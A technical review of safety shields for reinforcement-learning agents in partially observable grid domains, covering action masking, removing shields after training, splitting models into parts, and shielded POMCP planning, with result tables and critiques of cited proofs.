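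Masking also prevents a kind of false generalisation. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that are useless or harmful in most situations but essential in a few. An unmasked learner keeps lowering the probability of such an action wherever the action fails. Because a network uses the same weights for all situations, the probability also falls in situations the agent hasn't reached yet.

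Their theorem covers strategies that compute each action's score as a weighted sum of shared features. Suppose that action $a$ is worse than some valid action in every state visited so far, and that these states have features in common with an unvisited state $s^*$ where $a$ is valid. If all $n$ actions start with equal probability, then after $T$ updates

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

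where $K_T$ is the total downward push that has carried over to $s^*$.

They observed this in the game Craftax, where the action "descend" works only on a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of choosing it on a staircase fell from 1/43 to less than 1/10,000 within 50 million frames and took over 100 million frames to recover. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The final scores were much closer, at 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without one for the strongest of the three networks, so the mask mainly saved training time.

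In the maze from the first section, penalizing the agent for going south in cell 6 would also discourage it from going south in cell 7, where it needs to.

The training time a shield saves varies from domain to domain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that learning with a shield takes an order of magnitude fewer episodes. The 2023 version claims only that a shield "can improve" the speed of learning and the final performance.

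In one variant of the experiment, REINFORCE could observe the full state. It quickly learned the best strategy in all six domains, even without a shield, so hidden information is a large part of what makes the domains difficult. Another variant added rewards for getting closer to the target. The agent then learned faster during the first 1,000 episodes but sometimes ended up with a worse strategy, apparently because these rewards encouraged unshielded agents to take risks. The shield improved the results in every variant.

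### Why knowing the support helps less

The program that tracks the belief support is a state estimator. It needs the same graph as the shield but no winning region, so it would require less computation than the shield if it helped the learner as much.

Giving the learner the belief support helps when the agent has to remember something. Carr and colleagues describe an agent that sees either orange or blue at the start and has to choose a matching action much later, when the colour is no longer visible. A learner that receives only the current observation has to discover that the colour matters and find a way to store it. With the support, the task becomes trivial, because the support still shows which half of the model the agent is in.

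Even shielded agents learn faster when given the belief support as input. In Obstacle, shielded REINFORCE spent roughly 2,000 episodes learning what its observations meant when it received only those. With the support as input, it quickly learned to estimate its future reward.

But the support doesn't show the agent which actions are dangerous. In one Obstacle run, an unshielded DQN agent could have been in either of two columns of the grid, and going south was good in one but risky in the other. DQN estimated the future reward at 784 for south and 733 for west, so the agent went south twice and hit a trap.

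Carr and colleagues take such estimates as a sign that DQN struggles with uncertainty, but a perfect learner might make the same choice. Suppose that south is worth 950 points where it is safe and −1,000 where it leads into a trap, while west is worth 733 either way. South then has the higher average whenever the risk of the trap is below 11%, so an agent that maximises expected reward would go south even though a shield would block the move.

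Another test gave the learner even more information by combining the observation, the support and the shield's list of allowed actions into one input vector, but it left all actions available. In Obstacle, this unshielded agent did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the plain observation. The list of allowed actions is just another set of numbers to the network, so the agent has to take forbidden actions to learn what those numbers mean.

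### What happens when the shield goes away

Carr and colleagues give two reasons for removing a shield after training. The shield may be stricter than necessary, for instance when entering a bad state is unfortunate but not dangerous. A trained network is also easier to verify formally if the analysis doesn't have to include the shield. However, an agent that learned with the support as its input still needs the state estimator, and therefore the model, at run time. The study leaves removing the estimator to future work.

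In the experiment, the researchers trained REINFORCE with the shield for 1,000 episodes. They then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability $p$ that fell from 1 to 0. Learning continued in both cases.

The formula for masking shows why sudden removal is risky. REINFORCE gives each action $\alpha$ a score $z_\alpha$ and turns the scores of the allowed actions into probabilities:

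$$\pi_\nu(\alpha)=\frac{e^{z_\alpha}}{\sum_{\beta\in\nu(B)}e^{z_\beta}}.$$

After the agent takes action $\alpha$, the update changes the score of every action $\beta$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\nu(\alpha)}{\partial z_\beta}=[\alpha=\beta]-\pi_\nu(\beta),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. For a blocked action, both terms are zero. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, gave a theoretical justification for learning with masks in this way. But it also means that shielded training never directly lowers the score of a forbidden action.

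Suppose an agent has four actions, all with score 0, and the shield forbids one of them. Training raises the score of the best allowed action to 3. With the shield on, the agent chooses this action 91% of the time. When the shield is removed, the probability of the forbidden action rises from 0 to 4%. An agent that faces 20 such situations in an episode then has a 59% chance of taking a forbidden action at least once.

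If the shield instead stays on with probability 0.9 at each step, the risk is about 0.4% per situation and 8% per episode. The agent runs into a few disasters, lowers the scores of the actions that caused them, and has already learned something by the time the protection weakens.

The counts fit this explanation. If the first 1,000 episodes were shielded, as in the reward curves, all 1,867 violations with sudden removal fell in the remaining 4,000 episodes, affecting nearly half of them. The agent then learned from its failures, and the rate dropped to 10% after training. This is half the rate of the agent that never had a shield, probably because it had already learned where the rewards were while shielded. With gradual removal, the rate after training was 0.1%.

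The 2023 paper says that $p$ falls "by learning rate α" as the shield is phased out, but not how often. The learning rate for REINFORCE was 0.03. If α is that rate and is subtracted at each reduction, $p$ reaches zero after 34 reductions. The shield would be gone by about episode 1,034 if $p$ fell every episode. If $p$ fell only at each evaluation, every 100 episodes, the shield would remain partly active until about episode 4,400 and would partly explain the low count during learning.

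The 2022 version adds to the uncertainty by describing the shield's gradual removal in two ways, first as a falling probability of applying the shield and elsewhere as a shrinking penalty for forbidden actions. These methods differ because with a penalty the agent learns from every forbidden action it takes, even when no disaster follows.

Neither method guarantees safety. Once $p$ is below one, a learner that gives every action positive probability can take a fatal action. The averages of 27 and 5 mean totals of 162 and 30 violations across the six domains, which could all have occurred in a single domain. The table doesn't give the number of training runs or the variation between them, so another run might produce a noticeably different count.

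### Evidence against removing the shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studied a fully visible two-player Snake game, came to a less favourable conclusion about removing the shield. It trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps, then had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. The shield blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%. For an agent whose rewards encouraged risk-taking, the numbers of wins were as follows.

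| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield plus a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

When the shield was turned off, the agents trained with it did worse than the agent trained without one. Penalizing blocked actions helped only partly. The researchers suspect this is because the shield blocks actions well before a collision, so the agent doesn't learn to connect the penalty with the crash. They conclude that the shield has to stay on when the agent is in use.

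This result is compatible with the experiments of Carr and colleagues, because the Snake agents didn't learn during the games without a shield, whereas REINFORCE had thousands of episodes to adapt. A shielded start is also more valuable where unshielded learning works poorly. Unshielded REINFORCE often failed to find the goal in the sparse-reward domains, while the unshielded Snake agent became a good player by itself.

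Zabounidis and colleagues report an even sharper drop. Their masked Craftax agents scored between 30 and 46, depending on the network, but fell to −0.9 when the mask was removed. They propose keeping the real mask on while training the network to predict which actions are valid, then using those predictions as the mask. With this change, the strongest network scored 43.2 without the real mask.

The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is enough for a high score in a game but not for a safety guarantee. A wrong prediction in Craftax often just wastes a move, as when the agent tries to build something without the materials, but in a POMDP one wrongly allowed action can be fatal. A shield avoids such errors, and its check at run time takes little computation.

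### Where the shield helps little or does harm

In Evade, the shield barely improved REINFORCE. It often blocks no actions, and when it does block some, the agent can usually take an equally good action or scan the grid. Many of the blocked actions lead to a collision only with very low probability, so an unshielded agent that takes them usually avoids a collision and earns a similar average reward.

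The goal is also hard to find with or without the shield. A random agent reaches it in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield therefore shortens the average wait for the first reward from about 100 episodes to 12 or 13. The guarantee that a fair agent eventually reaches the goal doesn't help here, because each episode stops after 350 steps.

A related problem appeared in Avoid, where an unshielded agent learned to stay in its corner, out of reach of any patrol. It lost one point per step, for an average reward of −100. The best possible average was 991. A shield wouldn't prevent this lack of progress, because the agent was already safe.

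A shield can lower the reward when episodes are short. In Refuel, the shield sends the rover back to recharge just before it would get too far from a station. Since the rover's moves have uncertain results, it may need several attempts to get from one station to the next. When Carr and colleagues limited episodes to 13 steps, the shielded agent never reached the destination, while an unshielded agent often did by risking an empty battery.

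The unshielded agent earned more reward, although it violated the specification. The difference disappeared with longer episodes, which gave the shielded agent time for more attempts. With the shorter episodes, the agent can't satisfy both the deadline and the safety requirement, so the designer has to decide which matters more.

DQN, DDQN, PPO and discrete SAC all did better in Intercept with the shield than without it, but DQN and DDQN still failed to converge to the best strategy. Carr and colleagues suggest that these two may have had too little data to interpret the supports.

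The settings may also explain the weak results. The researchers mostly used the values from the library's examples and didn't tune them for each domain. All five learners had a learning rate of 0.03, which is 30 times the usual default for their optimiser. The paper also lists no activation function for the hidden layer of DQN and DDQN. If so, their networks could only compute weighted sums of the inputs, a severe limit, but the entry may refer to the output layer, where having no activation function is normal. The results are therefore poor evidence that learners of this type are unsuited to shields.

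A shield that blocks too much can hold back any learner. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares shields of different strictness for teams of agents. With a strict shield, trained agents did only slightly better than random ones because they could hardly move. A less strict shield balanced safety and performance better.

### Larger domains and newer tools

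In their 2025 paper on compositional shields, Carr and colleagues used the same five learners on four of the domains and added larger grids. They also reported how often the agents succeeded:

| Setting | Successful during learning | Successful after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 25% | 40% |
| One shield for the whole model | 90% | 95% |
| Shields for parts of the model | 75% | 95% |

Agents had zero violations with either kind of shield. The 5% of shielded episodes that failed after learning presumably reached the step limit, since a shielded agent can't fail in any other way.

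The paper isn't an independent replication. Its counts for the unshielded learner, 3,153 and 1,023, match those of the earlier experiment exactly, although it describes four domains instead of six. At least these counts seem to come from that experiment, and it is unclear which runs the success rates describe.

No other group appears to have repeated the learning experiments on these domains by late 2026, perhaps partly because of the software required. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shields are little used in reinforcement learning because connecting them to standard learning software takes expertise and a lot of engineering. Their Python library, TempestPy, makes this connection for fully observable MDPs and for games with several players, but it doesn't compute shields for POMDPs. Researchers who want to test newer learners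 on problems with hidden states therefore still have to build more of the software themselves.

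## Splitting a large model into parts with their own winning regions

The incremental algorithm needs one formula for the whole model, which grows with every state and transition. When a model is too large for this, researchers cut its state space into parts, compute a winning region for each part and combine the results at run time. Smaller parts also have smaller groups of states that share an observation, and therefore fewer supports. Obstacle(8) has about $2.9\times10^{17}$ supports, but a part of it with 37 states has at most $2^{37}-1$, or about $1.4\times10^{11}$.

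The difficulties arise at the borders between the parts. Whether the agent can win in one part depends on what happens after it leaves, and if it is unsure of its position, it may not notice that it has left.

### Rooms, exits and a queue

Shili Sheng, David Parker and Lu Feng describe one scheme in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. In their example, a robot moves on a six-by-six grid, which they divide into four rooms of nine cells, with doors between some of the rooms. The robot starts in the top left corner, $g_{11}$, and has to reach the bottom right corner, $g_{66}$, where $g_{ij}$ is the cell in row $i$ and column $j$. Each move takes it one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2.

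Each room becomes a small POMDP of its own. Room I, for instance, consists of its nine cells and four exits, $g_{14}$, $g_{15}$, $g_{41}$ and $g_{51}$, which are the outside cells where a move from inside the room can end. The exits are absorbing, so the small model doesn't describe what the robot does next. The algorithm then works backwards from the goal:

1. Each room takes over the AVOID and REACH states that it contains. In the example, only room IV has a REACH state.
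2. For each room with a REACH state, the program computes a winning region with the incremental algorithm and puts the neighbouring rooms in a queue.
3. It takes the next room from the queue and checks whether the neighbour's region contains exits of this room that aren't yet in its REACH set. If so, it adds them, recomputes the room's region and puts that room's own neighbours in the queue.
4. When the queue is empty, the union of all the rooms' regions is the result.

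In the example, the region of room IV contains $g_{46}$ and $g_{56}$, the two cells where the robot can arrive from room II. These cells become the goals of room II, and the program then repeats this step for the rooms that border room II. The algorithm terminates because the REACH sets only grow and there are finitely many exits.

### A winning cell that the rooms lose

The combined winning region can be smaller than the winning region of the whole model. Sheng, Parker and Feng show this on a second grid, which has obstacles in $g_{16}$ and $g_{24}$. A robot in $g_{14}$, just inside room II, can't safely go east or south, because it would hit the obstacle in $g_{16}$ with probability 0.2 if it went east and the one in $g_{24}$ with probability 0.8 if it went south. From $g_{15}$, however, the robot can get to the goal.

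Suppose for simplicity that the robot can always tell which cell it is in. It can then win from $g_{14}$ by going back into room I and trying again until it lands on $g_{15}$:

| Cell | Room | Move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_{14}$ | II | west | $g_{13}$ (80%) or $g_{12}$ (20%) |
| $g_{13}$ | I | east | $g_{14}$ (80%) or $g_{15}$ (20%) |
| $g_{12}$ | I | east | $g_{13}$ (80%) or $g_{14}$ (20%) |

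This takes 11.25 moves on average and succeeds with probability one, so $g_{14}$ is in the maximal winning region. The room-by-room algorithm misses it because each room's result depends on the other's. In room II, going west leads to exits that don't count as goals yet, so $g_{14}$ isn't winning. In room I, only $g_{15}$ counts as a goal. A robot that goes east from $g_{13}$ may end up in $g_{14}$, which is a dead end in that room's model, so $g_{12}$ and $g_{13}$ aren't winning either.

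The incremental algorithm failed in the same way on the states $x$ and $y$, which each needed the other as a shortcut. Here the circular dependency crosses the border between rooms, and it causes a failure even though the robot can observe everything. If the designer moved the border so that $g_{14}$ belonged to room I, all three cells would be in one room and the algorithm would find them.

### Exits that win only separately

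Losing a winning cell makes the shield stricter but no less reliable, whereas a gap in the correctness proof is more serious. The paper's lemma is that the union of the rooms' regions is productive. In the proof, a path leads from a winning support in one room to a support made up of exits, and the conclusion is that the neighbouring room's region contains this support. But the algorithm collects exits as single states, and a support containing two exits may not be winning even if each exit is winning on its own.

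Suppose the look-alike states $s_1$ and $s_2$ from the section on the exact method are both in room 2. A visible state $u$ in room 1 has a single action, which leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. Since $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2\}$ are both winning, both become goals of room 1, and $\{u\}$ wrongly appears to be winning. The agent enters room 2 with the support $\{s_1,s_2\}$, from which no strategy wins.

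The agent still stays safe, because no support in the union contains an AVOID state. But it may repeat the one allowed action forever without reaching the goal. The program could avoid this by passing whole supports between rooms. The incremental algorithm can already treat the winning supports of room 2 as stored sets when it computes room 1. It would then accept a set of look-alike exits only if one stored set contained them all.

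### Guiding a planner instead of a learner

Sheng, Parker and Feng use the regions to shield the planner POMCP, which doesn't learn a strategy in advance. Before every move, it simulates thousands of possible futures and builds a tree of histories. Each history $h$ in the tree has a visit count $N(h)$ and a set of particles, which are sampled states that stand in for the belief. Each simulation starts from a random particle and chooses the action $\alpha$ with the highest value of

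$$V(h\alpha)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h\alpha)}},$$

where $V(h\alpha)$ is the average return after taking $\alpha$ so far. The second term favours actions that the planner has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the tree, it continues with a simple rule such as random moves. After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

The program can apply the shield in two places. To prune at the root, it simulates each available action from the current particles before the search starts, and removes the action if a resulting support isn't in the winning region. For example, if the particles are in $g_{12}$ and $g_{13}$ and the cell $g_{15}$ is an obstacle, the program removes "east" because a slip from $g_{13}$ would end in $g_{15}$. To check during simulation, the program applies the same test to every simulated move and cuts off any branch that fails it.

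Both versions block unsafe moves at the root, but the planner's estimates differ. With pruning only at the root, later moves in a simulation may still pass through bad states. In the Obstacle problem, the penalty is 5 for a collision and 1 for a step, so a simulated route through an obstacle has a lower total penalty than a detour of six extra steps. The agent then heads for the obstacle until the shield blocks the last move. After stepping aside, the agent can head back toward the obstacle for the same reason.

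The experiments ran each method ten times, with 40,000 simulations per move. The table shows the average returns with the room-by-room regions. Reaching the target is worth 1,000.

| Model | States | Whole-model region within an hour | Unsafe visits per run, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, pruning at the root | Return, checking during simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | yes | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
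| Refuel(6,8) | 272 | yes | 20.4 | 861 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | yes | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | no | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks(6,3) | 4,157 | yes | 0.7 | 1,001 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks(8,4) | 37,000 | no | 0.5 | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks(9,6) | 1.2 million | no | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

The whole-model computation ran out of time on three models, and splitting produced a winning region for each of them. The largest Rocks model with a region computed for the whole model had 4,157 states, and the largest with regions computed room by room had almost 300 times as many.

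None of the 300 shielded runs, counting both kinds of region and both kinds of check, entered an unsafe state. If every run had the same risk, this would make a risk above 1% per run unlikely. For Rocks(9,6) alone, 20 safe runs only make a risk above about 14% unlikely.

The agent sometimes stayed safe without reaching the target. On Refuel(12,8), the average return was −248, so most or all of the ten runs must have ended without reaching it. The fairness theorem doesn't apply here because a planner that always takes the action with the best estimate isn't fair.

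Checking during simulation raised the return on all seven of these models, sometimes by more than 1,000, and the checks took little time. On Rocks(9,6), the planner needed 1.4 seconds per move with the checks and 0.9 seconds without a shield. On Refuel(6,8), it was faster with a shield because the shield removed branches the planner would otherwise have searched.

### When the particles miss a state

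A winning region applies to the exact support of a belief, but POMCP has only a sample of states, called particles. Sheng, Parker and Feng acknowledge that the particles may miss an unsafe state, and argue that a sufficiently large set can still provide safety. They discuss this problem only for pruning at the root, although checks during simulation also rely on particles.

If a state has probability $p$ in the belief, the chance that none of $N$ independent particles represents it is $(1-p)^N$. With the 10,000 particles used at the start of the experiments, this chance is negligible for $p=0.001$ but 37% for $p=0.0001$. The number of particles can also fall sharply during a run, because after each real move the planner keeps only those that match the new observation. If 10,000 simulations tried the action the agent took, and the agent then makes an observation that had probability 0.001,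 about ten particles remain. If a critical state has probability 0.01 in the new belief, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten represents it.

If an agent's true support in the maze is $\{7,8\}$ but its particles are all in cell 7, the shield would allow it to go south. That move takes the agent into the forbidden cell 11 if it is really in cell 8. The shield's computation is correct, but it gets the wrong support as input.

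*Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes a related problem, particle depletion, in which a few particles carry most of the weight. One remedy is to inject new particles that match the latest action and observation. This makes gaps less likely, but no finite number of samples rules them out.

Another option is to accept a probabilistic guarantee, as *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) does for a reach-avoid controller that works on particles. The guarantee assumes that a belief that is safe before a measurement is still safe afterwards. Resampling can break this assumption by copying unsafe particles too often, though this never happened in the paper's simulations and experiments. If the risk in each interval between measurements is at most $\bar\delta$, the probability of staying safe over $M$ measurements is at least $(1-\bar\delta)^M$.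 For 99% safety over 1,000 measurements, $\bar\delta$ has to be about one in 100,000.

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* uses a simpler solution for finite models with a known graph. Each history in the search tree stores its exact belief support along with its particles. The planner uses the particles to estimate returns and the support to decide whether a situation is winning.

### Local shields that all have to agree

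The 2025 paper on compositional shields by Carr and colleagues also cuts the model into parts and makes the exits absorbing. It differs in how it treats the exits and how it combines the parts:

1. The designer chooses sets of states $S_1,\dots,S_n$ that together cover the model. Part $i$ consists of $S_i$ and all direct successors of its states.
2. Each part takes over every AVOID state it contains, including those among its exits.
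3. If a part contains REACH states, they are its goals. Otherwise its exits are its goals.
4. The incremental algorithm computes a shield $\nu_i$ for each part. The parts don't wait for each other, so this can run in parallel.
5. At run time, an action is allowed only if every local shield allows it:

$$\nu(B)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\nu_i(B_i),$$

where $B_i$ contains the states of $S_i$ in which the agent may be.

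For Obstacle and Refuel, the researchers cut the grid into quadrants. For Evade and Intercept, they defined each part by the agent's quadrant and the other robot's, which gives 16 parts.

The paper's theorem covers avoidance. If each local shield keeps the agent out of the AVOID states of its part, an agent that uses only actions in the intersection never enters an AVOID state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the current support contains no AVOID state and the agent takes an allowed action. Each state in the support belongs to some $S_i$, and part $i$ contains all of that state's successors. If a successor were an AVOID state, $\nu_i$ would have blocked the action, so the next support contains no AVOID state either.

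This argument requires that $B_i$ never omit a possible state, but one of the paper's two ways of computing $B_i$ can omit one. That method gives each part its own state estimator, and the paper states that the union of their supports always equals the support of the whole model. This can fail when the agent leaves part 1 and later returns. In the model of part 1, the agent can't leave an exit, so the first observation that doesn't match the exit empties the support, which then stays empty. The paper's other method tracks one support for the whole model and passes each shield the states in its part. That method is sound as long as a shield allows every action when its part contains none of the states in the support.

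### Can the agent run out of allowed actions?

A shield that blocked every action would satisfy the theorem, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that an allowed action always remains. There are two ways the combined shield can end up blocking every action.

The local shields can contradict each other. In the look-alike states $x$ and $y$ of the earlier example, action $b$ is fatal in $x$ and action $a$ is fatal in $y$. If $x$ is in part 1 and $y$ in part 2, then $\nu_1(\{x\})=\{a\}$ and $\nu_2(\{y\})=\{b\}$, so an agent with the support $\{x,y\}$ has no allowed action. A shield for the whole model would keep the agent from reaching this support, but no local shield can, because in each part one of the two states is missing or is a harmless exit.

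An exit can also lead to a state that is already lost. In the earlier example, a car heads for a cliff and has to brake before the edge. If the border between two parts runs just past the last point where braking helps, the state behind the border is not itself an AVOID state, so the first part's shield lets the car cross. In the second part every action is fatal, so the second shield blocks them all. Absorbing exits are therefore too optimistic in this case, although the paper describes them as a conservative overapproximation.

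When no action is allowed, the masking formula divides by zero, so the result depends on the software. If the program then picks an arbitrary action, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Reaching the goal without knowing the part

For reach-avoid specifications, the paper gives a procedure but no theorem, and the procedure can fail even when the agent sees everything. It can count two neighbouring rooms without a goal as won because the agent can leave each room for the other, even if neither has a safe path to the goal.

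Having a winning support in each part is also not enough when the agent doesn't know which part it is in. Suppose the look-alike states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are in different parts, each with its own visible goal, so that $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2\}$ are each winning in their own part. If the agent doesn't know which state it is in, the intersection of the local shields allows only $a$, because $b$ is fatal in $s_2$. But $a$ never leads to the goal from $s_1$, so the agent may repeat it forever, even if it chooses fairly among its allowed actions.

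This situation is plausible in Obstacle, where the robot notices only traps and the exit, so it can't see the borders between the quadrants. Carr and colleagues mention a support with one state in the top left quadrant and one in the top right.

Sheng, Parker and Feng count an exit as a goal only after proving that it wins in the next part, so they can miss situations from which the agent could win. Carr and colleagues accept exits without this check, so they can keep situations from which the agent cannot win. For avoidance, they could correct this by deleting every exit support that loses in the next part and recomputing the shields until nothing changes. If the agent could also see every border it crosses, its support would always lie in a single part, and the local shields could never conflict.

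### How much time splitting saves

Carr and colleagues limited each computation to 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). The "states per part" column lists the paper's reported size for the split model.

| Instance | States | Whole model | States per part | Split model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
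| Obstacle(20) | 401 | timeout | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 6 s | 101 | 6 s |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | timeout | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 142 s | 1,833 | 120 s |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | timeout | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade(16,2) | timeout | timeout | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
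| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | timeout | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Splitting brought no gain on the smallest Obstacle and Refuel models. On the larger ones that both methods finished, splitting was 4 to 11 times as fast as not splitting. The savings are limited because each part also includes surrounding cells, which makes it much bigger than a quarter of the grid.

The paper claims that the method computes shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the table doesn't support this if size means the number of states. The largest model the whole-model method finished has 10,368 states, and the largest listed size the split method handled is 49,235, less than five times as many. Within Obstacle, the largest solvable model grew from 257 to 401 states.

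The size of Evade(16,2) is unknown because building the whole model timed out. Scaling up the state count of the ten-by-ten grid by the number of possible positions of the two robots gives roughly 100,000 states, ten times the previous maximum. The claimed gain could be true of the number of supports, which the paper doesn't report. The Rocks results from 2023 come closer to that gain, with a stricter time limit of one hour.

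Neither paper measures how many actions the split shields block that a whole-model shield would allow, so it is unclear how much freedom the agent loses in exchange for the shorter computation.

### Learning with split shields

In small domains, agents with split shields needed slightly more training data than agents with a single shield. They also reached the goal less often during learning, but just as often afterwards. Carr and colleagues note that the split shields don't steer the agent to the goal as easily. In the failed episodes, the agent may have run out of time while moving between parts, or it may have had no allowed actions left. The published figures don't separate these cases.

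In domains too large for a single shield, agents with split shields collected clearly more reward than unshielded agents. Splitting also allowed an agent to begin training episodes in any part of the model, instead of always at the usual starting place, so it could practise near the goal before it was able to find its way there. With this method, learning converged after about 2,000 episodes instead of 3,500.

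The researchers chose all the cuts by hand. They suggest automating this with spectral clustering, which finds groups of states with few transitions between them. Fewer transitions mean fewer exits to check, but the counterexamples above suggest that a good border should also separate states that look different and avoid cutting through places where the agent may have to go back and forth.

### Other ways to shrink the problem

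A planner can also compute a region for only the next few steps. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that moves among pedestrians. The 2023 shields can't handle pedestrians whose possible movements nobody has modelled. The new method predicts their paths with a neural network and draws a circle around each predicted position, with a radius based on recent prediction errors. In the paper's example, the radius for an error rate of 5% is 0.736 cells one step ahead and 1.329 cells two steps ahead. The robot must also stay two cells away from each circle.

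At every step, the program computes the supports from which the robot can stay clear of the circles up to the prediction horizon, and POMCP plans within this region. The method can handle hundreds of pedestrians, but its guarantee is weaker in return. The guarantee covers the average probability of keeping the distance and assumes that the robot sees the pedestrians' current positions. A robot that is safe for two steps may also have no safe action in the third.

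*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* leaves out supports that are irrelevant to the final phase of the task. In the largest test, where the model had 43,200 states after task progress was added, its method took 191 seconds to find the relevant winning supports. Its planner had more difficulty reaching them. When the task was to reach a target and avoid traps, the planner's probability of success was 0.69 on a 10-by-10 grid, 0.33 on a 50-by-50 grid and zero on a 120-by-120 grid.

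Part of this drop comes from the search rather than the task. On the 50-by-50 grid, the planner scored 0.53 on the stricter task of repeatedly visiting the target while avoiding traps. Any strategy for the stricter task also solves the easier one, so a score of at least 0.53 was possible on the easier task.

For a team of agents, a designer can split the shield by agent instead of by region. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* compiles a description of safe joint behaviour into one small automaton per agent. Each automaton uses only its own agent's observations, so the agents don't have to communicate. But the designer has to write the description by hand, whereas a winning region is computed from the model and the specification.
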